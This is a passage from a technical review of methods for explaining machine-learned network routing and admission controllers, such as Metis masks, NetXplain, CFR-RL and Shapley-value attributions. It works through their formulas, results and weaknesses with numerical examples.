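Meng and colleagues also describe hypergraphs for placing network functions on servers, connecting phones to base stations, and scheduling jobs in a computing cluster, but they tested only the routing one.

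### The search for a mask

Let *W* be a matrix of mask values with the same shape as *I*. The search looks for the *W* that solves

$$\min_W\; D(Y_W,Y_I)+\lambda_1\lVert W\rVert+\lambda_2 H(W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le W_{ev}\le I_{ev}$$

where *e* stands for a path and *v* for a link. The constraint keeps the value at 0 wherever a path does not use a link.

The first term, *D*, measures how much the mask changes the controller's output. *Y_I* is the output with all connections at full strength, and *Y_W* is the output under the mask. For discrete choices, such as which path to take, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For real-valued outputs, such as delays, it is the squared error:

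$$D(Y_W,Y_I)=\sum Y_W\log\frac{Y_W}{Y_I}\quad\text{or}\quad\sum\lVert Y_W-Y_I\rVert^2$$

If the original controller gives one path a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the mask changes these to 64% and 36%, *D* is 0.24.

The second term adds up the mask values, so that the search favours explanations with few connections. The third is the entropy of the mask:

$$\lVert W\rVert=\sum_{v,e}|W_{ev}|,\qquad H(W)=-\sum_{v,e}\big(W_{ev}\log W_{ev}+(1-W_{ev})\log(1-W_{ev})\big)$$

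A connection adds nothing to the entropy when its value is 0 or 1, and it adds the most, 0.69, when its value is 0.5. The entropy term therefore pushes each connection towards being clearly important or clearly unimportant.

Meng and colleagues point out that without the entropy term, the search could give every connection the same value, which would explain nothing. For example, suppose the mask halves every demand and every capacity. Link utilisation does not change, so a good controller would probably choose the same paths, yet the size penalty falls by half. The entropy term penalises such a mask. But a mask with every value near 0 has almost no size or entropy penalty, so only *D* rules it out, because a controller that has lost all its connections can't reproduce its original output.

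To apply the constraint, Meng and colleagues search over a matrix *W*′ of unrestricted numbers and convert it with a gate:

$$W=I\circ\operatorname{sigmoid}(W')$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, it turns 0 into 0.5 and 2 into about 0.88. The symbol ∘ denotes multiplying each entry by the matching entry of *I*, which sets unused combinations to 0. Gradient descent can then give *W*′ any values without breaking the constraint.

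### The penalties in the two-path example

For RouteNet, Meng and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.25 and λ₂ to 1. With these settings, four possible masks on the seven connections have the following penalties, before adding *D*.

| Mask | Size penalty | Entropy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.88 | 4.85 | 5.73 |
| Three at 0.95, four at 0.05 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 2.15 |
| Nearly 1 everywhere | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
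| Three nearly 1, four nearly 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The flat mask in the first row and the sharper one in the second are almost the same size, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from the entropy term. The sharper mask has the lower total loss as long as its *D* exceeds the flat mask's by less than 3.57. That margin allows a very large change in output. If the flat mask left the output unchanged, the sharper one would still have the lower total loss even if it made the controller certain to choose, for both demands, a path it had originally given a probability of only 18%.

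The mask that keeps every connection is therefore harder to beat than a flat mask. It reproduces the output exactly and has a penalty of 1.75. Removing four connections completely lowers the penalty by 1, or 0.25 per connection. So λ₁ is the penalty for keeping a connection, much as α is the penalty for each leaf in cost-complexity pruning. Once the mask values have settled near 0 or 1, a connection is worth keeping only if removing it would raise *D* by more than 0.25, roughly the change from 90% to 64% in the earlier example.

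Gradient descent does not always find the best mask, however. The slope of the two penalties with respect to a single mask value is

$$\lambda_1+\lambda_2\log\frac{1-W_{ev}}{W_{ev}}$$

which is zero at 0.56 with these settings. Above 0.56 the penalties push a value up towards 1, and below it they push the value down towards 0. A connection with no effect on the output could therefore finish with a high score merely because the search started it at 0.6. Rerunning the search from several random starting points would reveal such cases, but Meng and colleagues do not report doing this.

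They also contradict themselves about λ₁. In an appendix on parameter settings, they write that raising it exposes more critical connections to the operator, while elsewhere they write that it exposes fewer. The formula shows that "fewer" is correct. Let *F*(*W*) stand for *D* + λ₂*H*, let *W*ₐ be the best mask when λ₁ = *a*, and let *W*_b be the best mask for a larger value *b*. Since each mask is the best for its own setting,

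$$F(W_a)+a\lVert W_a\rVert\le F(W_b)+a\lVert W_b\rVert,\qquad F(W_b)+b\lVert W_b\rVert\le F(W_a)+b\lVert W_a\rVert$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling *F* leaves ‖*W*_b‖ ≤ ‖*W*ₐ‖, so raising λ₁ can never increase the sum of the mask values. In the paper's measurements, the mask values fell as λ₁ rose. An operator who wants a shorter list can therefore raise λ₁.

### Results on NSFNet

Meng and colleagues ran the search on the closed-loop version of RouteNet. The five connections with the highest mask values were these.

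| Path | Critical link | Mask value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 7 → 10 → 9 | 6 → 7 | 0.886 | Shorter |
| 1 → 7 → 10 → 9 | 1 → 7 | 0.880 | Shorter |
| 7 → 10 → 9 → 12 | 10 → 9 | 0.878 | Less congested |
| 8 → 3 → 0 → 2 | 8 → 3 | 0.875 | Shorter |
| 6 → 4 → 3 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 0.874 | Less congested |

The last column gives the researchers' own explanation of each choice. For the first row, they compared three candidate paths from node 6 to node 9. The shortest starts with the link to node 7 and the other two start with the link to node 4, so the first hop determines whether traffic takes the shortest path. In the third row, two paths of equal length lead from node 7 to node 12. They split at node 10, where one goes through node 9 and the other through node 11. The link from node 11 to node 12 was severely congested, and the controller avoided it by choosing node 9.

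In both cases the critical link is the one at the fork, where an engineer would look. The explanation also identifies the decision that produced the low delay, which is more specific than "this path has a low delay".

About 10% of the connections had mask values above 0.8. If the average path has two or three links, NSFNet has 364 to 546 connections, so an operator would need to examine roughly 36 to 55. That is manageable, but the number of demands grows with the square of the number of nodes. At the same rate, a network of 49 nodes would have about 500 to 700 critical connections. The operator could raise λ₁ to shorten the list.

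The search took 80 seconds on average over 50 traffic samples. Meng and colleagues argue that this is fast enough even for a live network, since routing in a well-configured network rarely changes as often as every few tens of seconds.

It is unclear why the highest score is only 0.886. Above 0.56 the penalties push a value towards 1, and strengthening a critical connection should normally also bring the output closer to the original. The search may have stopped before the values settled, because the sigmoid function flattens near 1 and slows further progress. If so, the scores partly reflect how long the search ran. In any case, only 0.012 separates the first connection from the fifth, so the order within the top five means little.

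### How much the results validate the masks

To check that the masks were reasonable, Meng and colleagues added up the mask values on each link and found that the totals had a correlation of 0.81 with the link's traffic. This is weak support, because a link that many paths use will usually have both a high total and a lot of traffic, whatever the individual mask values are.

The two-path example shows how weak the correlation is as evidence. Suppose every mask value is 0.5, so that the mask contains no information about which connections matter. Each link's total is then half the number of paths that cross it. If the two demands are equal, the correlation with traffic across the eight links is 1. If the demand from *a* to *g* is twice the other, the correlation is still 0.92. A better test would divide each total by the number of paths on the link, or compare the correlation with that of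 randomly shuffled masks.

The labels "shorter" and "less congested" have a similar problem. A controller optimized for low delay will choose most of its paths for one of those two reasons, so the labels would probably fit connections with low mask values too. To check this, someone would have to label a mix of connections with high and low mask values without seeing the values.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations can be wrong, but they expect operators to spot the rare errors easily because the explanations are short and clear. Operators may be able to spot an absurd explanation this way, but a plausible wrong one is harder to notice, as in Zheng and colleagues' example of the scheduler that seemed to run the shortest job first.

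Even a correct mask shows only which connections matter to the controller's output, and these are not always the ones that matter to the network. In the third row of the NSFNet results, both candidate paths begin with the link from 7 to 10, so the choice between them does not depend on that link. But if that link failed, the network would lose both paths, whereas losing the link from 10 to 9 would still leave the congested alternative.

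A connection can also get a high score when it makes no difference that users would notice. If two paths have almost the same delay, weakening the connection may switch the controller from one path to the other. For discrete choices, *D* counts changes in the output regardless of how much they affect performance. Like VIPER, a mask search could take performance into account by measuring the change in network delay instead of the change in routing.

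Operators can test link failures directly by deleting a link from the topology, recomputing the routes and using RouteNet to predict the new delays, as Rusek and colleagues demonstrated in 2019. Each link takes one run, and the results are in units that operators already use. In *RouteNet*, Rusek, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2020) extended the model to packet loss and used it to choose where to add a link. The average relative error of its predictions was at most 15.4% on a 17-node network absent from the training data.

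Another difficulty is that real networks are never partly masked, because a path either uses a link or does not. RouteNet was trained only on such all-or-nothing cases, so its output with a connection's mask set to 0.3 is an extrapolation that nobody can check against a measurement.

### Graph explainers and known answers

Metis's search closely resembles an earlier method from machine learning. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, set out to explain graph neural networks, which pass messages between the vertices of a graph as RouteNet does. Their method multiplies the graph's adjacency matrix, which records the vertices that each edge joins, by a sigmoid mask. It then looks for a mask that preserves the model's prediction while keeping both its size and its entropy low:

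$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(Y=y\mid A\circ\operatorname{sigmoid}(M)\big)+\text{size penalty}+\text{entropy penalty}$$

Here *A* is the adjacency matrix, *M* is the matrix of adjustable numbers and *y* is the model's prediction. At the end, the program discards edges with low values, leaving a small subgraph as the explanation. Metis applies the same idea to the connections between paths and links, and adds the squared-error form of *D* for models that predict numbers.

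GNNExplainer explains one prediction at a time. For routing, it would produce a separate mask for each demand, showing which connections influence the path chosen for that demand. Metis produces one mask for the whole routing, so an operator can't tell from a connection's high mask value which demands would take a different path if that connection were weaker.

GNNExplainer also masks the features of vertices, such as a link's capacity. Ying and colleagues replace a masked feature with values drawn at random from the data rather than setting it to 0, because 0 may itself be informative. The same problem arises in routing, where multiplying a demand by 0.05 gives the model a very light demand, not an unknown one.

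Unlike the NSFNet study, the GNNExplainer evaluation had known answers to check explanations against. One test used a random graph of 300 vertices with 80 five-vertex "houses" attached. The model had to classify each vertex by its position in a house, so a correct explanation should pick out the edges of that house. On four artificial datasets, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives, and 43.0% more accurate on the hardest. Such a test can still mislead, because a model may reach the right label through some other clue, but it can show that an explainer is clearly wrong.

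Nobody has published a test of this kind for Metis's routing masks. Such a test could use a network in which only one demand has more than one path, so the controller has a choice at only one fork. The mask should then give a high value to the connection at that fork. If other connections scored just as highly, operators would have reason to distrust the masks on real networks.

One of the alternatives that GNNExplainer outperformed was attention, which some graph networks use to learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Routing controllers use it too. In *Spatial-Temporal Reinforcement Learning for Network Routing with Non-Markovian Traffic* (2025), the agent calculates an attention coefficient for every pair of neighbouring nodes. Using these coefficients as an explanation requires no search, but Ying and colleagues object that an edge has the same attention value for every prediction,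 although it may be essential for one and irrelevant to another. Attention might therefore show that a router gives weight to a certain neighbour, but not for which destination.

### Faster masks

Metis has to repeat its search for every new traffic matrix. *NetXplain* (Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela et al., 2021) trains a second graph network on examples that Metis has already solved, so that it can predict the masks in a single step. This network has the same structure as RouteNet and starts from RouteNet's trained weights, but its last stage takes the final states of a path and a link and produces a mask value for that pair.

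The gain in speed is large. Both programs ran on an ordinary processor, and the error is the average relative difference from Metis's masks.

| Network | Nodes | Metis, seconds per mask | NetXplain, seconds per mask | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFNet | 14 | 98 | 0.012 | 2.4% |
| GBN | 17 | 151 | 0.021 | 11% |
| GEANT2 | 24 | 191 | 0.029 | 4.5% |

GBN has the largest error because NetXplain had not seen that network in training. Its training examples came from the other two.

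Training requires about 15,000 solved examples, which would take one machine 17 days at 98 seconds each, so the method is worthwhile only for uses that need a great many masks. Pujol-Perich and colleagues suggest two such uses but leave experiments on both to future work. A vendor could test a controller on thousands of traffic patterns before selling it and look for cases where it relies on unexpected links. An optimiser could use the masks to decide which paths to try changing next.

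The errors are measured against Metis's masks, so they show how closely NetXplain copies Metis, not whether either is right. NetXplain also copies any flaws in those masks. It may not preserve the ranking of connections, because a 2.4% error on a mask value of 0.88 is 0.021, which is more than the gap between the first and fifth connections on NSFNet.

These masks also explain delay predictions rather than routing decisions. Pujol-Perich and colleagues apply them only to RouteNet, which takes a routing as input and predicts its delays. A high mask value means that the connection matters to the predicted delays. That could help an engineer find a bottleneck, but it does not explain why a controller chose one path over another.

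### Critical flows as the controller's action

CFR-RL identifies critical parts of the routing without a separate explainer, because it chooses which flows to reroute. It selects 10% of the flows for its linear programme to reroute and leaves the rest on ECMP. Its reward depends on the resulting maximum link utilisation, so a flow is "critical" here if rerouting it helps reduce that utilisation.

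Zhang and colleagues compared CFR-RL with a rule that an engineer might try first, rerouting the same number of flows by choosing the largest ones on the most congested links. Performance here is the lowest possible maximum utilisation divided by the maximum achieved, averaged over all test traffic. The shares of traffic rerouted on the last three networks are for artificial traffic with a few very large flows.

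| Network | Nodes | CFR-RL's lead in performance | Traffic rerouted by CFR-RL | Traffic rerouted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 12 | 7.4% | 21.3% | 32.7% |
| EBONE | 23 | 12.2% | 11.2% | 25.9% |
| Sprintlink | 44 | 1.3% | 11.3% | 23.6% |
| Tiscali | 49 | 3.5% | 11.2% | 24.5% |

CFR-RL performed better on every network while moving much less traffic. The largest flows on the busiest links are therefore not always the best ones to move. One reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest, is that those flows may have no emptier path to move to when all links are fairly full. This is also a reason not to use traffic volume to validate Metis's masks, since a good measure of importance should sometimes differ from volume.

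Which flows are critical also depends on the objective, so a list of critical flows is incomplete without it. CFR-RL is trained to reduce the maximum link utilisation, and it also gave lower delays than the rules on three of the four networks. On EBONE, the rules gave lower delays when the traffic included a few very large flows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that moving those flows relieved links that were not the busiest but still added delay.

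The selections are easy to check, unlike mask values. An operator can remove one flow from the list, solve the linear programme again and see how much the maximum utilisation rises. On Abilene, where CFR-RL selects 13 flows, checking all of them takes 13 extra runs. The operator can then confirm each result on the real network by leaving that flow on its default path.

CFR-RL does not explain its selections, though. Its policy is still a neural network, and the operator sees only the selected flows. It also works at a coarser level than Metis, because a selected flow may cross several links and the list does not show which of them made rerouting worthwhile. The linear programme's solution partly fills this gap by showing which links limit the maximum utilisation.

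### Newer explainers and controllers

Later explainers address some weaknesses of mask searches, but the papers introducing them do not include tests on routing. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) introduces SHypX, which explains any neural network that takes a hypergraph as input. It samples smaller hypergraphs in which each connection is either present or absent, so the model never processes a connection at 30% strength. The paper also describes SubgraphX, which uses a tree search to find important subgraphs instead of adjusting fractional weights. Either approach would make it easier to interpret a routing explanation as "the controller would choose the same paths with only these connections".

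Work on explainers for computer networks has mostly moved to other tasks and other forms of explanation. *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (2025) deals with models that identify types of traffic. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) explain controllers through networking concepts that people already use. They tested it on video streaming, congestion control and denial-of-service detection, and report fidelity of 93% to 99%.

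Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, point out a weakness in this approach. Someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and Agua cannot verify that they cover everything the model uses, so an explanation can look plausible and still leave something out. Metis's masks have a similar limit because they score only the connections between paths and links. If a controller changes a path because a demand exceeds a certain size, the mask can show where the change matters but not that the demand's size caused it. Finding that cause requires a method that scores the inputs, such as Shapley values.

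Some newer routing controllers also lack the matrix that Metis masks. RouteNet takes a set of paths as input, so each path's use of a link is part of the calculation. LOGGIA outputs only link weights, and a shortest-path algorithm then computes the paths. An explainer could instead mask links in the topology, as GNNExplainer would, and measure how much the link weights change. This would show the operator which parts of the network influence a given weight, but the operator would still have to work out which demands change paths when that weight changes.

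## Measuring which inputs drive a routing agent

A Shapley value measures how much one input, such as a link's utilisation, contributed to a controller's output. It applies to the measurements the controller reads, unlike a mask value.

The method comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Here the participants are the inputs. Suppose a routing agent reads the utilisation and delay of the northern path before deciding whether to send a flow there. Its probability of choosing north is 50% on average over the states it meets, but 10% when utilisation is 90% and delay is 40 milliseconds. Dividing this difference of 40 percentage points between the two inputs requires knowing what the agent would do with only one of them.

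| Known inputs | Probability of choosing north |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Utilisation only | 30% |
| Delay only | 40% |
| Both | 10% |

Revealing utilisation first lowers the probability by 20 points, and revealing delay then lowers it by another 20. In the opposite order, delay accounts for 10 points and utilisation for 30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so utilisation gets −25 points and delay gets −15, which add up to −40. For any number of inputs, the formula is

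$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all inputs and *v*(*C*) is the output when only the inputs in *C* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *C* come before input *i*.

The number of subsets doubles with each added input. An agent with 18 inputs has 262,144 subsets, while one that reads three measurements on each of 37 links has about 10³³. SHAP, the most widely used software for computing Shapley values, therefore relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to predict the Shapley values for any state.

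### eXplaNet and the RSIR routing system

Murcia, Caicedo and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for RL-based Networking Solutions*, use a ranking of inputs to improve a routing agent. Their pipeline, eXplaNet, records the agent's behaviour, trains several surrogate models on it and keeps the one that best mimics the agent. It then ranks that model's inputs by importance, and engineers use the ranking to adjust the agent.

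They applied it to RSIR, a routing system for software-defined networks. RSIR keeps its Q-values in a table, so this is not a test on a neural network. Its "reward" is a cost that the agent minimises:

$$R=\beta_1 b+\beta_2 d+\beta_3 l$$

Here *d* is a link's delay, *l* is its packet loss, and *b* is a bandwidth term that falls as available bandwidth rises. All three are normalised, and RSIR weights them equally.

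The training data came from an emulation of GÉANT, the European research network, with 23 nodes, 37 links and 16 recorded traffic matrices. Each surrogate learned to predict RSIR's Q-values from the link measurements and route information.

| Surrogate | Variation in Q-values explained (R²) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.91 | 225 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 642 |
| Ridge regression | 0.82 | 882 |
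| Linear regression | 0.80 | 887 |

XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many decision trees, did best on both measures. But the two columns are hard to reconcile. R² is normally 1 minus the ratio of the error to the variance of the Q-values, so the reported figures imply a variance of about 2,500 for XGBoost and 4,900 for the random forest. The surrogates may not have been tested on the same data.

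Available bandwidth ranked first, delay second and packet loss last. Murcia and colleagues then tried different sets of weights that followed this ranking and kept the two best. The table compares both with the original RSIR.

| Measure | Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Weights 0.65, 0.35, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Route length | Up to 8.66% shorter | Up to 7.28% shorter |
| Link delay in busy hours | 19% lower | 13% lower |
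| Throughput | Higher on 14 of 16 matrices, by up to 1.67% | Higher on 7 of 16, by up to 1.44% |
| Packet loss | Lower on 3 of 16 matrices, by up to 64% | Lower on 9 of 16, by up to 69% |

The original RSIR had up to 19% lower delay than the new versions in quiet hours. Murcia and colleagues suggest that the new versions sometimes take an extra hop to reach a larger link, but this conflicts with their finding that the new versions chose shorter routes on all 16 matrices.

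The version that ignores packet loss reduced loss on three times as many matrices as the version that gives it some weight. Full links probably cause most of the loss, so an agent that looks for spare bandwidth also avoids loss. A low rank for packet loss therefore does not mean the operator should care less about it.

The paper does not compare the guided search with an unguided one, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed to these gains. If the three weights add up to 1 and change in steps of 0.05, there are only 231 combinations to search.

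The ranking also says little about how RSIR chooses routes. For a weighted sum of independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times its distance from its average:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

RSIR's Q-values are accumulated costs, and the cost weights all three measurements equally, so the measurement that varies most should tend to rank first. Packet loss may have ranked last only because most links lost few packets.

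Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) object more generally, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, that Shapley values for a Q-value explain a prediction of future reward, not the agent's behaviour or performance. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move north, and would do so without knowing its position. Its vertical position still gets a contribution of −0.5 in the row farther from the goal, because the expected reward is lower there. The same objection applies to *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (2026), which finds that processor shortfalls and traffic dominate the value function shared by three agents.

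### Correlated inputs

Delay on a link rises with utilisation. Suppose a link is idle half the time and congested half the time, and either measurement is enough to distinguish the two states. One agent diverts traffic when utilisation is high, and another does so when delay is high. The two agents make the same decision in every state they meet. Each has a 100% probability of diverting traffic when the link is congested, 50 percentage points above its average.

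How the 50 points are divided depends on how the program hides an input. The marginal method replaces the hidden input with values from randomly chosen states, regardless of the known inputs. It gives all 50 points to utilisation for the first agent and all 50 to delay for the second. If retraining turned the first agent into the second, the ranking would reverse even though the routing stayed the same. The method also tests the agent on combinations that may be physically impossible, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes, such as a congested link with no delay.

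The conditional method draws replacements only from states that match the known inputs. Either measurement alone then reveals the congestion, so each gets 25 points for each agent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that marginal values are much easier to estimate than conditional ones.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that with correlated inputs, no ranking can reflect a single model, survive retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, two equally informative inputs with correlation ρ can receive credit in the ratio

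$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

When two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, one gets about 5.3 times as much credit as the other, and which one is random. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduces reversals in the ranking to below 1%, but equally informative inputs then tie. Murcia and colleagues do not report retraining their surrogate, so their ranking of bandwidth and delay may not be reliable.

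SVERL, the method that Beechey and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses conditional hiding and applies it to the policy itself. The program runs the agent and records the states it visits. To hide some inputs, it finds the recorded states that match the remaining ones and averages the agent's action probabilities over them:

$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

Here *s*_C contains the known inputs, and *p*^π is the probability that the agent is in state *s*′ given those inputs. The result is the policy that best imitates the agent using only those inputs. Shapley values calculated from this policy explain the agent's behaviour.

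SVERL can also explain performance by measuring the total reward when the agent uses this policy in the state of interest and the original policy everywhere else. This explanation can differ from the explanation of behaviour. For example, if a road sign makes a car turn left at a junction where both directions are equally fast, the sign affects the car's behaviour but not its journey time.

Conditional hiding can credit an input that the agent does not read, which is a drawback for debugging. In the two-agent example, it gives delay 25 points even for the agent that reads only utilisation, although a broken delay sensor would not affect that agent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends forcing an input to a chosen value when the purpose is debugging. The proof by Caraker and colleagues also still applies to conditional hiding when inputs have equal causal effects.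 In the example, conditional hiding avoids reversals only by reporting a tie.

The method also needs many recorded states that share each value of a measurement. If a value occurs in only one recorded state, knowing that value identifies the whole state, so the measurement appears to influence the agent's decisions even if the agent ignores it.

### Rejected requests in optical networks

In an elastic optical network, operators divide the spectrum of each fibre into narrow slots. A request to connect two nodes needs a block of neighbouring free slots along its whole path. In the studies below, a learned agent either picks one of the shortest paths or rejects the request, and a fixed rule assigns the first block that fits. The agent's inputs are the bit rate, the two end nodes and five measurements for each path, including the number of free slots and the position of the available block.

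Ayoub, Natalino and Monti (2024), in *Towards Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Optical Networks*, trained a random forest to imitate a routing agent and applied SHAP to the forest. The agent had 28 inputs and chose among five candidate paths on the NSFNet network, with 320 slots per link. They compared three versions of the training.

| Training | What pushed the agent towards rejection |
|---|---|
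| Reward of 1 for serving a request, 0 otherwise | Few free slots on the shortest path, but also many free slots on the third or fourth |
| Reward of 1 for serving a request, −1 otherwise | An available block high in the spectrum; sometimes many free slots on the shortest path |
| As above, with impossible paths ruled out | Mainly the positions of the available blocks and the number of free slots |

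The total number of free slots on the shortest path was the most important input in the first version but relatively unimportant in the third, so a ranking of inputs describes one trained agent rather than the routing problem in general.

The random forest also imitates the agent imperfectly. In the worst test of the second version, a third of the agent's decisions that the forest classed as rejections were not rejections. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Network Routing Optimization* (Xiu, 2024) also combines supervised learning with SHAP, to identify critical links for a software-defined routing agent.

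In *Beyond Performance*, Mehyeddine, Natalino and colleagues (2025) avoided the stand-in by adapting SVERL to the agent's own action probabilities. They studied proactive rejection, in which the agent rejects a request that the network has room for. Their agent had three candidate paths and 18 inputs.

On NSFNet, a shortage of slots on the shortest path influenced the agent most strongly towards rejection. Requests that needed many slots also tended to be rejected, which makes sense because the reward is the same for large and small requests. Having plenty of free slots on the third path sometimes favoured rejection too, which Mehyeddine and colleagues interpret as a strategy to save capacity for later.

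That interpretation needs a separate test. Rejecting a request gives up a reward of 1, so it benefits the agent only if the saved spectrum lets it serve extra requests later whose discounted rewards total more than 1. Shapley values for the action probabilities cannot show whether this happens. A simulation could test it by accepting the request and comparing the outcome with that of rejecting it.

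On a German network, every input contributed either positively or not at all to rejection. Mehyeddine and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to reject requests without relying on specific signs from the network, but if an agent ignored its inputs, every Shapley value would be zero. The values are also positive partly because the states were selected for ending in rejection. In each state, the values add up to the probability of rejection minus its average, and that difference is usually positive when the agent rejects the request. Large average free blocks pushed the agent towards rejection more than small ones did, which is a stronger sign of a flaw.

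### Rejected network slices

A network slice is a virtual network with its own share of a physical network's processors and bandwidth. In *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control*, Asdikian, Amro and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to admit or reject slices on a 15-node network. They used an exact solver to check whether each slice would fit. The agent admitted 42% of requests, all of which fitted. It rejected the other 58%, although half of those (29% of all requests) would also have fitted.

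SVERL attributed the unnecessary rejections mostly to the state of the network, such as node connectivity and free bandwidth. The slice's demands for processors and bandwidth were among the least important inputs. Asdikian and colleagues suggest that the requests were too similar for these demands to matter, although processor demand ranged from 5 to 20 units per node.

The reward function offers a simpler explanation for the agent's caution. Admitting a slice that fits earns its revenue-to-cost ratio *r*, which is between 0 and 1, and admitting one that does not fit costs 0.4. Rejecting a slice earns 0.4 if it would not have fitted and nothing if it would. If *p* is the probability that the slice fits, and later requests are ignored, admitting it is better only when

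$$pr-0.4(1-p)>0.4(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{0.8}{r+0.8}$$

With a ratio of 0.5, the agent should reject any slice that has less than a 62% chance of fitting. Its inputs are mostly totals and averages, which cannot always show whether a particular slice will fit, so it will likely reject some slices that would have fit. An operator could reduce these unnecessary rejections by lowering the reward for correct rejections, but could not learn this from the ranking of inputs.

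### What a ranking leaves out

A rule such as "if utilisation exceeds 80% and delay exceeds 30 milliseconds, use the southern path" contains two thresholds, a condition that combines them and an action. A ranking of inputs by importance would show only that utilisation and delay matter. That ranking could stay the same even if the agent switched paths at 60% utilisation instead of 80%.

A two-input example shows how Shapley values lose interactions. Suppose utilisation and delay are each high half the time, independently of each other. One agent switches paths only when both are high, and another switches when either is high. The inputs' Shapley values for each agent in the four possible states are as follows, in percentage points.

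| Utilisation, delay | Agent that needs both | Agent that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 37.5, 37.5 | 12.5, 12.5 |
| High, low | 12.5, −37.5 | 37.5, −12.5 |
| Low, high | −37.5, 12.5 | −12.5, 37.5 |
| Low, low | −12.5, −12.5 | −37.5, −37.5 |

Averaging the sizes of the values gives 25 points for every input in both agents, so the two rankings are identical even though the agents disagree in half of all states. The individual values keep some of the information that averaging loses. In the slice study, for example, a high number of occupied links favoured rejection in some states and admission in others. This suggests that its effect depends on other inputs, but an engineer would still have to work out how.

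Averaging an input's contributions over many states also hides the direction of its effect. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, prove that an input's average contribution to the probability of an action is always zero over the states that the agent visits. Researchers therefore average absolute values, which discards the signs. Plots can show the direction and approximate thresholds. For example, Murcia and colleagues plot how the predicted Q-value changes as one measurement varies.

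Each set of values also applies to only one action. The optical agent with three paths has four actions, so fully explaining one decision takes four sets of 18 values. The set for rejection shows what made the agent more likely to refuse the request, but not which path it would otherwise have chosen.

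## Fidelity, tree size and network performance

A ranking of inputs does not predict what a controller will do. A tree or formula does, so researchers can compare its actions with the teacher's. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of test states in which the two agree:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi^*(s_i)]$$

Here *n* is the number of test states, π* is the teacher, π̂ is the student, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when they choose the same action.

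Fidelity counts disagreements, while network performance depends on what they cost. If *c̄* is the average reward lost per disagreement, the total loss over *n* decisions is

$$\text{loss}=n\,(1-F)\,\bar c$$

In the earlier two-path example, the loss from a wrong choice was 0.1 when both paths were idle and 7 when path A was nearly full. Suppose tree X makes mistakes only when both paths are idle, and tree Y only when path A is nearly full.

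| | Tree X | Tree Y |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in 1,000 decisions | 150 | 10 |
| Fidelity | 85% | 99% |
| Cost of each disagreement | 0.1 | 7 |
| Total loss | 15 | 70 |

Tree Y has much higher fidelity than tree X but loses almost five times as much reward. To lose less reward than tree X, it would have to make at most two mistakes in 1,000, a fidelity of 99.8%. For the same reason, the formulas extracted for load balancing could earn similar rewards while sending flows to different links.

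Routing complicates the definition of fidelity, because a network-wide controller chooses a whole set of paths in one action. NSFNet has 182 demands. If a student picks the teacher's path for each demand 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it reproduces the complete routing only 16% of the time. A paper could report either figure as "fidelity". Split ratios almost never match exactly, so researchers report an average error instead, but this also ignores how much each error affects network performance. An error that adds 2% of a link's capacity to its load is harmless at 60% utilisation but overloads the link at 99%.

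### How the test states change the score

In the two-path example, a decision tree limited to one test could use either of two rules. One sends long flows to path A and short flows to path B. The other sends flows to B when A is nearly full and to A otherwise. Each rule's fidelity depends on how often A is nearly full in the evaluation data, even if the mix of long and short flows stays the same both when A is nearly full and when it isn't.

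| Test data | Rule based on flow length | Rule based on A's load |
|---|---|---|
| A never nearly full | 100% | 71% |
| A nearly full in 2% of states | 98% | 72% |
| A nearly full in half of states | 50% | 86% |

An operator who tested on quiet traffic would choose the length rule, which sends long flows onto a nearly full path.

It also matters whether the teacher or the student was in control when the program recorded the states. Most tests use states from the teacher's runs because they are easy to collect, but the loss formula above is exact only for states that the student visits.

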